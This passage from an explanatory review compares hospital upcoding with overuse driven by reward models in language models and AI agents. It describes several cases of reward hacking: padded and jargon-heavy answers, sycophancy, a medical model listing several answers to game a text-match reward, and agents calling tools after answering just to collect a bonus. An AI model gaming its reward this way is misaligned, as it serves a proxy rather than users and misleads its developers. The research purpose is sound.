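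Patients at the converted hospitals are unlikely to have become so much sicker than patients elsewhere in seven years. Dafny notes that deaths were trending downward while the codes were becoming more severe. Use of the expensive group fell significantly after 1996, following bad publicity and lawsuits. These would not have made patients' pneumonia less severe, so the fall is further evidence that the codes had reflected something other than illness. However, some hospitals may have overreacted and stopped using the code for patients who qualified for it.

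Ownership does not fully explain upcoding. Non-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit competitors were almost as likely to upcode as the for-profit ones. They may have copied their competitors' methods or come under more budget pressure. Silverman and Skinner also found that hospitals in financial trouble upcoded less than financially sound ones, which fits less well with the budget explanation.

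Coding also costs money, because somebody has to find and document each complication. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) examines a 2007 reform of the payment groups. Before the reform, hospitals used high-paying codes more often where the gap in payment was larger, but afterwards this relationship disappeared. The paper suggests that hospitals now base their coding less on revenue, partly because of the cost of documentation. AI documentation tools could lower that cost.

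High codes kept spreading, though. Angry Bear's blog post *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Payment Growth* quotes a study of hospital discharges in five US states. The number of discharges with the most intensive coding rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019. After adjusting for changes in patients, lengths of stay and hospitals, the study estimated that the rise would have been 13% if coding behaviour had stayed the same. By this estimate, changes in coding accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. But according to the study, some of the higher codes may have described patients accurately.

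### Newborns who weigh 1,490 grams

A baby's weight is easier to study than a complication, because it is a number and there is no medical reason for unusually few babies to weigh about 1,500 grams. Germany has used birth weight to set payments for newborn care since 2003, when it replaced daily payments with diagnosis-related groups. Lighter babies usually need longer and costlier care, so the payment rises as weight falls, in jumps at eight thresholds. A baby of 1,490 grams earned the hospital about €13,500 more than one of 1,510 grams. *Is it good to be too light?* (Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann, 2017) gives an example from 2010 in which a difference of five grams, between 1,004 and 999, raised the payment from €26,052 to €46,042.

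Jürges and Köberlein analysed official records of German births from 1996 to 2010. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519. The researchers estimated how many weights staff had changed by measuring the surplus of births in the 30 grams below each threshold.

| Threshold in grams | Extra births recorded just below it, 2003–2010 | Extra payment, € million |
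|---|---|---|
| 600 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 750 | 665 | 6.8 |
| 875 | 114 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,941 | 20.8 |
| 1,250 | 1,160 | 9.0 |
| 1,500 | 3,908 | 45.7 |
| 2,000 | 3,051 | 26.1 |
| 2,500 | 1,044 | 3.2 |
| All | 12,133 | 114.0 |

The distribution did not shift in this way at 700, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,700 grams, where payment does not change, or among stillborn babies, whose weight does not affect what the hospital receives. This makes more accurate scales or a change in rounding a less likely explanation for the shift. Some recorded weights already clustered just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams before 2003, so payment does not explain all of the bunching. Hospitals may also have wanted to report more very small babies, or better survival among them.

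The size of the reward mattered, though less consistently than if staff had simply been motivated by profit. Across the five thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards, the share of weights that staff had shifted was 5 to 6 percentage points higher for each additional €1,000. Staff responded much less to year-to-year changes in the reward at a given threshold. They shifted few weights at 875 grams, despite a large jump in payment, and Jürges and Köberlein suspect that staff found that number harder to remember.

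Jürges and Köberlein also found that staff were more likely to record a false weight for babies who would probably need a long stay. They suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the extra money would help cover a baby's expensive care. A hospital that only wanted money would have lowered the recorded weight of every baby near a threshold who was likely to survive. Staff rarely changed the weights of babies with poor chances of survival, but there was a plainer financial reason for that. If a baby died within the first few days, the hospital received a flat payment of about €3,000 whatever the recorded weight.

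The false weights could still have benefited the babies if hospitals spent the extra money on them or if doctors followed guidelines for smaller infants. Reif and colleagues tested this with records of all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011. At first sight, babies just below most thresholds received more care than babies just above. They stayed longer, had more procedures and were less likely to die in hospital.

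Selective recording would produce this result even if the lower weight had no effect on treatment, because staff had chosen babies who needed more care and were likely to survive. Reif and colleagues therefore adjusted for the babies' health at birth, excluded those who died on the first day and compared babies within the same hospital. The apparent benefits then disappeared or reversed at six of the eight thresholds. They remained at 2,000 and 2,500 grams, and Reif and colleagues attribute those remaining benefits to health differences that their data did not capture. That explanation is plausible but unproven, so the case that treatment did not change is stronger for the smallest babies.

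### When the record and the care both change

In *Supplier-induced demand for newborn treatment*, Shigeoka and Fushimi (2014) studied a Japanese reform that introduced fixed payments for many hospital services but still paid separately for each day in neonatal intensive care. This made intensive care more profitable relative to other services. Hospitals then used more of it and also manipulated the birth weights in their records more often.

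The baby's recorded weight determined how many days of intensive care the insurer would pay for. The limit was 21 days above 1,500 grams, 60 days between 1,000 and 1,500, and 90 days below 1,000. Recording a 1,505-gram baby as 1,495 grams therefore allowed up to 39 more paid days. At about ¥85,000 a day, these were worth up to ¥3.3 million, but the hospital collected the money only if the baby stayed in intensive care.

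In Germany, by contrast, a hospital qualified for the extra money as soon as it recorded the lower weight, whatever it did next. This difference in payment rules probably explains much of the difference in results. If the code itself brings the payment, a hospital can falsify the record instead of providing extra care. If the code only lets the hospital bill for more services, it has to provide those services, or claim to have done so, before it gains anything.

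After the Japanese reform, babies under 1,500 grams in intensive care stayed nearly five days longer, an increase of about 10%. Stays did not clearly increase for heavier babies, many of whom had already reached their 21-day limit. Changing the recorded weights did not cause most of the longer stays, since few babies were close enough to a threshold. The reform gave hospitals a reason both to change recorded weights and to keep babies longer.

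Some of the longer stays in intensive care may not have been overuse. Total time in hospital rose by only about two days, an increase that could be due to chance, so some babies may have spent days in intensive care that they would otherwise have spent in an ordinary ward. Deaths did not detectably change, but they were too rare to show whether the extra care helped.

### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

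Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans according to each member's *risk score*, which it calculates largely from recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, most doctors earn the same amount for a visit whether they list one illness or five. The same person can therefore have a higher score in a private plan without being any sicker.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. If a plan received a hypothetical $12,000 a year for a member, a 6% higher score would add $720 and a 16% higher score would add $1,920. The plan would receive the extra money even if the member never saw a doctor again that year. Geruso and Layton calculate that the extra coding costs the public billions of dollars.

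In its March 2025 report to Congress, MedPAC similarly estimated that risk scores in private plans would be about 10% higher that year than the same members would have had in traditional Medicare, even after Medicare's standard reduction for coding differences. It put the cost at about $40 billion. Medicare was then phasing in a new formula that ignores some of the diagnoses that plans recorded most freely, so the figure may not apply to later years.

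Insurers reply that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out illnesses their patients have, and that private plans report higher scores because their records are more complete. Comparing the two programmes cannot refute this, because the comparison shows only that they record different amounts of illness, not which record is more accurate.

Medicare can pay too much even if every additional diagnosis is correct. It bases the price of a diagnosis on the costs of patients in traditional Medicare whose doctors recorded it. Those doctors are more likely to record serious cases than mild ones. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a lung disease. Ten have a serious form that adds $3,000 a year to their costs, and ten have a mild form that adds $500. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the serious cases, Medicare will set the price at about $3,000. A plan with the same mix of patients that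 accurately records all 20 cases will receive about $60,000 for illnesses that cost it $35,000.

This overpayment shows that Medicare can pay the wrong amount even when the diagnoses are accurate. It doesn't require fraud, and it isn't upcoding in the strict sense. It also isn't overuse of medical care, since none of the 20 patients has received an unnecessary treatment.

### What codes do to the evidence of overuse

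Some apparent overuse of care in claims data is therefore overuse of a code. A researcher who measures care by the amount billed, or by the severity of the recorded illness, will count the patient with the irregular heartbeat as receiving 44% more care after someone adds a complication to the record. Including the cost of upcoding in an estimate of unnecessary treatment would overstate how much treatment is unnecessary.

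Upcoding can also hide overuse. Researchers usually adjust for how ill patients are, often using the same records that determine payment. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 similar patients, of whom 40 are ill enough to need a scan, and each hospital scans 60. The first hospital correctly records 40 patients as severely ill, but the second records 60. An analyst who relies on the records will find 20 unnecessary scans at the first hospital and none at the second.

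This problem could affect some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. Surgeons cannot easily bill for a caesarean they did not perform, and a long-term care hospital would have trouble hiding that a patient had gone home a week earlier. But nobody outside the room can confirm how many minutes a therapy session lasted.

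## Do language models overproduce the surface features their reward models favour?

Studies of writing style mostly avoid the problem of upcoding, because anyone can count the words in a language model's answer, whereas a therapist's timesheet can be wrong. These studies still have to show that the reward model caused the extra words and that readers did not want them.

For a language model to overuse a feature such as length, the reward model must score the feature above its worth to readers, and training on those scores must make the feature more common. Many studies test only one of these conditions, but either can hold without the other. A reward model may overrate long answers while a strong KL penalty keeps the language model's answers short. Training may also lengthen answers simply because the longer ones are better.

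### How much of the reward came from length?

Early researchers saw answers grow longer during training on human preferences, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested both links by training small Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, user votes on answers to technical questions, and computer-generated comparisons of conversations.

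The longer response was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, in 56% to 63% of pairs. But the scores of reward models trained on these pairs correlated strongly with length, at 0.55 to 0.72 among eight answers to the same question.

Singhal and colleagues tested the second link by sorting answers into narrow bands of similar length and comparing the average reward in each band before and after training. Suppose answers of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) score 0 and answers of 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If training only moves the model from 100-token answers to 200-token ones, the average reward rises by 1, although answers of any given length score no higher than before. The last column shows how much of the gain remained within the bands.

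| Comparisons | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The technical answers were already close to the maximum length, which probably explains why length contributed less there.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's answers in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks. With the ordinary reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

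Even if the judges also overrated length, that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model to each general question averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptively. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful, and the study does not show how much was overuse.

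### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended this work to formatting. To test whether judges and reward models favoured a feature such as bold text, they removed it from responses that contained it and recorded which version each model chose. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in about 87%. Reward models varied widely. One chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%.

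Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is right only if the formatting has no value, but a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. Their next experiment avoids this problem because they created the bias themselves, by adding comparisons in which a response with a list always beat one without. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the new reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

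The researchers then used these reward models to train language models, which tests the second link. Bold text and lists became more common, and the increase depended on which bias the researchers had planted. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new answers throughout training than when it scored a single batch at the start. However, training with the reward model that had no planted comparisons also increased formatting, so deleting examples of a feature from the data did not stop it from becoming more common.

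### Padding, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used people's choices as the standard instead of 50%. It studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The study concerns only the first link, because the researchers did not train a language model on the scores.

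A long answer may contain more facts than a short one, so comparing the two does not isolate length. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write an answer and then lengthen it while changing nothing else. Rewriting can also change the style by accident, so they had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared the two rewrites. Any quirks that rewriting introduces should appear in both.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they mostly used researchers' questions about language technology. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because judging them required expertise,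 which makes that comparison less independent than the others.

Four reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often.

The reward models chose jargon far more often than people did, but still in slightly less than half of pairs, so training on their scores might not make jargon more common. Padding is more likely to spread because it won most of its comparisons. Even for padding, the effect depends on how much the scores differ, which a count of wins does not show.

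Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement reflects differences among people. For length, the reported agreement rate implies that people voted unanimously on only about one pair in six. The overall preference rates are more reliable because they average over many pairs.

A reward model can come close to people's average preference and still misjudge individual pairs of answers. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people, who chose them about half the time, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. Guessing at random would have led to disagreement on about 50%, so the reward models were not much better than chance at predicting which sycophantic answers people would like. The AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also further from people's average, choosing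 the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the training data of all four reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12 across the five features, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices.

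Jargon had a small advantage in the training data, although people disliked it in the experiment. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies real expertise. The reward models then learn to reward jargon, even when a rewrite has added it without adding expertise. Fine-tuning the reward models on comparisons in which the jargon-heavy answer lost reduced their preference for jargon by about 26 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

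The training data explain less about length. Length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer. All four reward models also learned from the same dataset, so they provide less evidence than four independently trained models would. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still includes length and the number of paragraphs among the features that can distort scores.

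### Does training still make answers longer?

Training can still lengthen answers a great deal. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a benchmark of user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Training with a modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, an improvement comparable to or better than that from standard training, with answers averaging only 1,178 tokens. To the extent that the benchmark measures quality, the extra length from standard training was overuse.

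Penalising length directly can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model and penalised it for each token. The model gave shorter answers, but it became overconfident and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

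*Cliff* (2026) helps to explain when training lengthens answers. It analyses the training method described earlier, in which software compares several attempts at the same question and gives each an advantage. Multiplying each attempt's advantage by its length and adding up the results gives the overall pressure on length. Suppose two correct attempts have 300 tokens each and two wrong ones have 200. With advantages of +1 and −1, the sum is

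300 + 300 − 200 − 200 = +200

and training favours longer answers. If the correct attempts are the shorter ones, the sum is −200 and training favours shorter answers.

*Cliff* concludes that a model can't exploit length under this method, because longer attempts earn more reward only if they are more often correct. That conclusion assumes the reward measures correctness. If the reward comes from a reward model instead, the sum is positive whenever the higher-scoring attempts are longer, whether or not they are better. With correlations as strong as those Singhal and colleagues measured, length would therefore increase. It would stay roughly the same if the reward model's scores didn't depend on length.

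Some recent reward models may nearly ignore length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes several Skywork models as trained to have no length bias, and finds some overcorrection in them.

By the same calculation, an accurate reward will also lengthen answers if longer attempts are correct more often, so an increase in length does not prove that the reward is biased.

### Lists with hundreds of answers

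A written rule can encourage length just as a learned reward model can. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a ranked list of answers, because a doctor often needs to consider more than one. Since they wrote the reward themselves, their study tests only the second link.

One reward rule gave full credit if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. Another divided the credit by the answer's position, so a correct answer in fourth place earned a quarter of the credit. Under both rules, adding a guess at the end could raise the reward but never lower it. A third rule also divided the credit by position, but used an AI judge instead of text matching to decide whether an item was correct.

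| Reward for the main model | Average items in list | Lists containing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.4 | 40.0% |
| Full credit for any position | 5.9 | 56.6% |
| Credit divided by position | 17.0 | 61.6% |
| Credit divided by position, with AI judge | 4.5 | 60.9% |

The 17-item lists contained the correct answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the judge-based version's lists, and a doctor would have to read almost four times as many suggestions. The incentive to add guesses does not fully explain the lengths of the lists. When position matters, a guess in tenth place earns at most a tenth of the credit, so the rule that ignored position should have produced the longer lists, but it did not.

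When the researchers started from four other models, the first two rules produced lists that averaged more than 700 items, though many of these may have been repeats, which earn no reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that training made the models less likely to produce the token that ends an answer. Some models also wrote very long lists without any list reward. One trained to imitate worked multiple-choice answers averaged 142 items, and the main model averaged 186 before training when prompted to reason step by step. The longest lists therefore seem to result more from a failure to stop, which the reward did not correct, than from learning to add items for more reward.

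The model exploited its reward more clearly on questions that asked for one answer. The reward checked only whether the correct text appeared somewhere in the response, and the model began to put several answers in the space meant for one. Its accuracy fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2%, according to an AI judge told to penalise multiple answers.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a developer's account of its own commercial product, covers both links. It reports that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking for verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

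The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, which mentioned creatures even more often. OpenAI then found that one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality with instructions to use playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response outside that setting. This does not yet show that the reward was responsible, because instructions to be playful could produce more mentions of goblins without any special training.

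To test the first link, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

For the second link, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training. These mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread through later training data. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

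OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

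The report gives only relative frequencies, so a rise of 175% could mean an increase from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4,000 to 11,000. If mentions tripled both in Nerdy responses, from 800 to 2,400 per million, and in other responses, from 10 to 30 per million, the habit would still be rare outside the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI also does not report a comparison run without the reward, so other changes in training may have contributed. There is good evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures and that these became more common, though no outsider has checked it. The evidence of overuse is weaker, because a goblin metaphor does readers very little harm and OpenAI did not measure how many disliked it.

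### Do readers want long, structured answers?

If readers want long answers with lists, a reward model that favours them may be correcting underuse. The evidence supports this for lists, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did. However, each participant judged at most three pairs of answers per feature, so the study could not show whether people tire of lists when almost every answer contains one.

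Whether people prefer a longer answer depends on what the extra words contain. Zhang and colleagues analysed votes from Chatbot Arena and found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers to questions from the same site without intending to add anything else, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. Readers seem to want more information, which usually takes more words, but the reward models rewarded extra words even when the information stayed the same. The objection therefore fails for padding, although it may hold for much of the length that training adds.

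Some features become far more common than people's preferences would suggest. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used two versions of a Llama model, one trained on human preferences and one not, to continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words without this training and 51.4 times with it, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is unreliable, because 0.6 per million in a text of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. But nearly all the words that became significantly more common with the training were also more common than in the original abstracts.

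Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of these words. People chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Under the usual rule for reward models, this corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.1. By the odds formula given earlier, that difference would multiply the odds of the preferred wording by about 2.6 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and by about 120 with a weight of 0.02. A slight preference can therefore greatly change what a model writes. The calculation shows only that this explanation is possible, because Juzek and Ward did not train a model on the ratings, and the two Llama versions also differed in other ways.

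The people who compare answers for developers may also have different tastes from the people who read them. Juzek and Ward recruited participants mainly from Africa, with some from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire people in lower-income countries for this work. Tastes can also change. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found signs that evaluators treated "delve" differently from other overused words, perhaps because they had begun to associate it with AI. People may like a word when it is rare but find it annoying once it is common, and a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot account for this.

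## Do AI agents rewarded for using tools use them too much?

Extra words take up some of a reader's time, but an unnecessary tool call also uses computing power and adds material the model must process before it answers. Tool calls are easier to study than writing style in one respect, because trainers usually write the tool bonus themselves and researchers can compare the same model trained with and without it.

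### A bonus for zooming in

Kim and colleagues made this comparison with Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom into parts of a photograph. They trained it further on about 1,200 questions about where objects are in space, such as which of two things a man is facing. At the start of this training, the model used zoom in about 20% of its attempts.

One version of the training used only an outcome reward. Another used

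reward = C + L × C × T

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is 1 if the attempt contains at least one zoom and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the size of the bonus. Kim and colleagues took L from an earlier method and do not print its value.

In a third version, the model could not zoom during training or testing. A fourth used the outcome reward plus a term that encouraged the model to vary its attempts. The main test had 5,250 multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, and the second had 1,200 questions about depth and distance.

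| Training | Final tool-use rate | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Outcome reward | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Outcome reward and tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Outcome reward, zoom banned | 0% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Outcome reward and variety term | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

Compared with the outcome reward alone, the bonus led the agent to use the zoom on about 98 more of every 100 attempts and to answer 0.7 more of them correctly. That is about 140 extra attempts with a zoom for each extra correct answer. Zooming takes little compute, so the bonus could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer is very harmful.

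However, the gain of 0.7 points may not be real. An AI judge identified the option each response chose, and human checkers disagreed with it on 3 of 128 responses from the outcome-reward model and 8 of 128 from the bonus model. On the second test, the bonus model was 2.2 points less accurate, a difference of about 26 questions out of 1,200. Chance may explain some of that difference, but the result doesn't suggest that the extra zooms were useful.

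The places where the bonus model zoomed also suggest overuse, because it mostly zoomed in on the same places more often. Partway through training, it made roughly three times as many zooms per question as the outcome-reward model, but its zooms overlapped one another just as much and matched the objects named in the question about equally well.

The run without zooming ended 1.1 points below the outcome-reward run, even though the outcome-reward run had almost stopped zooming by the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that early zooms help the model learn to read the whole image and then become unnecessary. The variety term supports this idea, because it improved accuracy only when the model could zoom. With zooming banned, accuracy was 57.8%. A low final tool-use rate therefore doesn't prove that the tool was useless during training. But the bonus model had the tool throughout and gained very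 little from the extra practice.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 6,000 training questions. The tool-use rate started near 40%. It fell to almost zero with the outcome reward but rose to 100% with the bonus. They also tried a bonus that shrinks as the model uses the tool more often on a question and disappears at a target rate. Tool use still reached nearly 100% within 20 training steps. This is surprising because such a bonus should stop encouraging more tool use once the rate reaches the target, but they don't report the target.

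They then repeated the comparison on medical images, using a different model and a wider set of tools that could read text, detect objects and mark out regions. The model trained with the bonus used tools almost always, and its accuracy was 47.23%, compared with 46.34% for the model trained with the outcome reward. If the test had 451 questions, which would fit these percentages, the bonus produced four more correct answers.

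The earlier analysis predicts this steady rise to 100% when training has no KL penalty, and the training objective that Kim and colleagues published does not include one.

### Why requiring a correct answer does not prevent overuse

The zoom bonus may seem safe because a wrong answer earns nothing. But the bonus can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share q of its attempts with the tool and a share n of its attempts without it. (Here q is an accuracy, not the tool-use rate.) The average reward is q × (1 + L) with the tool and n without it, so training favours the tool when

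q × (1 + L) > n, or equivalently L > n / q − 1

Suppose a model earns 1 point for each correct answer, plus a bonus if it used a tool to reach that answer. If its accuracy is 60% without the tool and 55% with it, any bonus above about 0.09 points makes using the tool earn more on average. A bonus of 0.1 would therefore teach the model to use the tool, even though it would give five fewer correct answers in every hundred.

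The tool's cost widens the range in which overuse occurs. If using the tool costs 5% of the value of a correct answer, and accuracy without it is 60%, the tool is appropriate only when it raises accuracy to at least 65%.

| Reward | Training favours the tool when its accuracy is above | Overuse occurs when its accuracy is between |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 60% | 60% and 65% |
| Bonus of 0.1 for correct answers | 54.5% | 54.5% and 65% |
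| Bonus of 1 for correct answers | 30% | 30% and 65% |

A bonus of 1 is plausible. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus of the same kind in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula makes it as large as the reward for a correct answer. With that bonus, training favours using the tool unless doing so cuts accuracy by more than half.

Requiring a correct answer also concentrates the bonus on easy questions. The average bonus for using the tool is L × q, so it is largest on questions the model usually answers correctly. When every attempt at a question is correct, an outcome reward alone gives them all the same reward, and the software that Kim and colleagues used discards the question. With the bonus, attempts that zoom can earn more than attempts that don't, so the question can stay in training, but the model can learn only to zoom from it.

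The same bonus can still correct underuse if the tool would raise accuracy but the model rarely tries it.

### When a bonus helps, and when the model answers first

Dong and colleagues found both effects. Their model could zoom, rotate or flip an image, and draw points and lines on it. They compared training on the outcome reward alone with training that also gave the bonus for correct answers that used at least one tool call.

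On scanned documents that the researchers had often rotated or flipped, the bonus raised the score from 62.6 to 71.1. A model often has to reorient such a page before reading it, so the bonus probably corrected an underuse of tools. But on one set of questions about fine detail in large images, the bonus lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 80.3%.

Dong and colleagues also noticed that the model often gave its answer before it called the tool. The reward formula requires a correct answer and a tool call in the same attempt, but in any order. A call made after the answer is a clear case of empty performance, because it earns the bonus but cannot have contributed to the answer. They give examples but do not report how often this happened.

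The bonus increased the number of calls only modestly, from near one per question. This increase isn't comparable to the jump from 20% to 100% that Kim and colleagues saw, because the two studies measured different things. The bonus rewards only the first call in an attempt, so a model that already makes about one call per question has little more to gain. DeepEyes, the model for which other researchers designed this bonus, averaged 1.0 calls per question during training. The amount of extra activity matches what the rule rewards, much as therapy minutes clustered at 720.

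### Rewarding any good call, or only the one that counts

Dong and colleagues' own method rewards good tool use rather than any tool use. The first stage of training uses questions with a known correct tool call, such as the box around a particular object or the rotation that turns a page upright. They compared two ways of scoring an attempt.

One reward scores the tool calls throughout an attempt and keeps the best score. It led to very many calls, a lot of them redundant. The other requires the model to state which of the resulting images contains what it was asked to find, and scores only the call that produced that image. The model made relatively few calls with this reward.

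The difference comes from how the rewards treat an extra call. If only the best score counts, another call may raise the reward and can never lower it. Suppose each zoom has an independent 30% chance of finding the object. Three zooms then have a 66% chance of finding it, and six have an 88% chance. The model has the same reason to keep zooming as the medical models had to keep adding guesses to their lists. If the model must instead name the successful image, extra zooms help only if it can recognise which one worked.

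Some of the extra calls may still have been useful practice. The models then went through a second stage of training that rewarded only correct answers in the proper format. Afterward, the model first trained on the best-score reward did better than the one trained on the other reward at finding small details (43.4% against 39.7%), but worse on the rotated documents (60.3 against 65.4). The model trained on both rewards scored higher than either on both tests (46.5% and 77.3) and averaged a moderate 3.4 calls per question.

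The number of calls is a poor guide to their value in other parts of the study too. When Dong and colleagues reduced the penalty for zooming in on too large an area, calls rose from 2.13 to 3.20 per question and accuracy rose from 42.9% to 46.3%. But when they included upright pages in the first stage of training for rotated documents, the final model made 6.98 calls per question and scored 67.1, compared with 4.26 calls and a score of 79.4 for the model trained without those pages.

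The second stage also tests whether tool use continues after a tool reward stops. The model kept making about three to five calls per question, although the reward no longer depended on them. This fits the earlier prediction that a habit can persist after the bonus that created it ends, but the calls may also have continued because they helped the model answer correctly.

### More tool calls without a bonus

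Tool use can grow without an explicit bonus. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with the programming language Python. The models first learned to imitate solutions that used Python, then were rewarded for correct answers, with no bonus for using tools. During the second stage, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

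Zeng and colleagues attribute the increase to the lack of a penalty for tool calls, which puts the model in the same position as the doctor whose insurer covers the full cost of treatment. The model's best choice is then to make a call that raises its probability of success from 90% to 90.01%, even if the call takes a minute of computing.

This explains the overuse of calls that help slightly, but not of calls that make no difference. An outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages those, so their number can drift up or down during training.

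Some of the increase was clearly worthwhile, because the models also became far better at mathematics. The table compares the original models with the trained ones, so the differences reflect imitation as well as the outcome reward. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model and test | Calls per problem, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5, 2.2 | 60.7%, 92.3% |
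| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 1.4, 4.5 | 10.4%, 40.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 1.5, 8.6 | 2.9%, 23.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.0, 0.5 | 91.4%, 94.1% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 1.4, 3.2 | 23.3%, 56.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 1.4, 4.1 | 15.0%, 54.7% |

To find out how many calls the models needed, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call. The smaller model's calls on GSM8K fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. Most of its calls on easy problems had therefore been unnecessary, although the extra training may also have made it better at working without Python.

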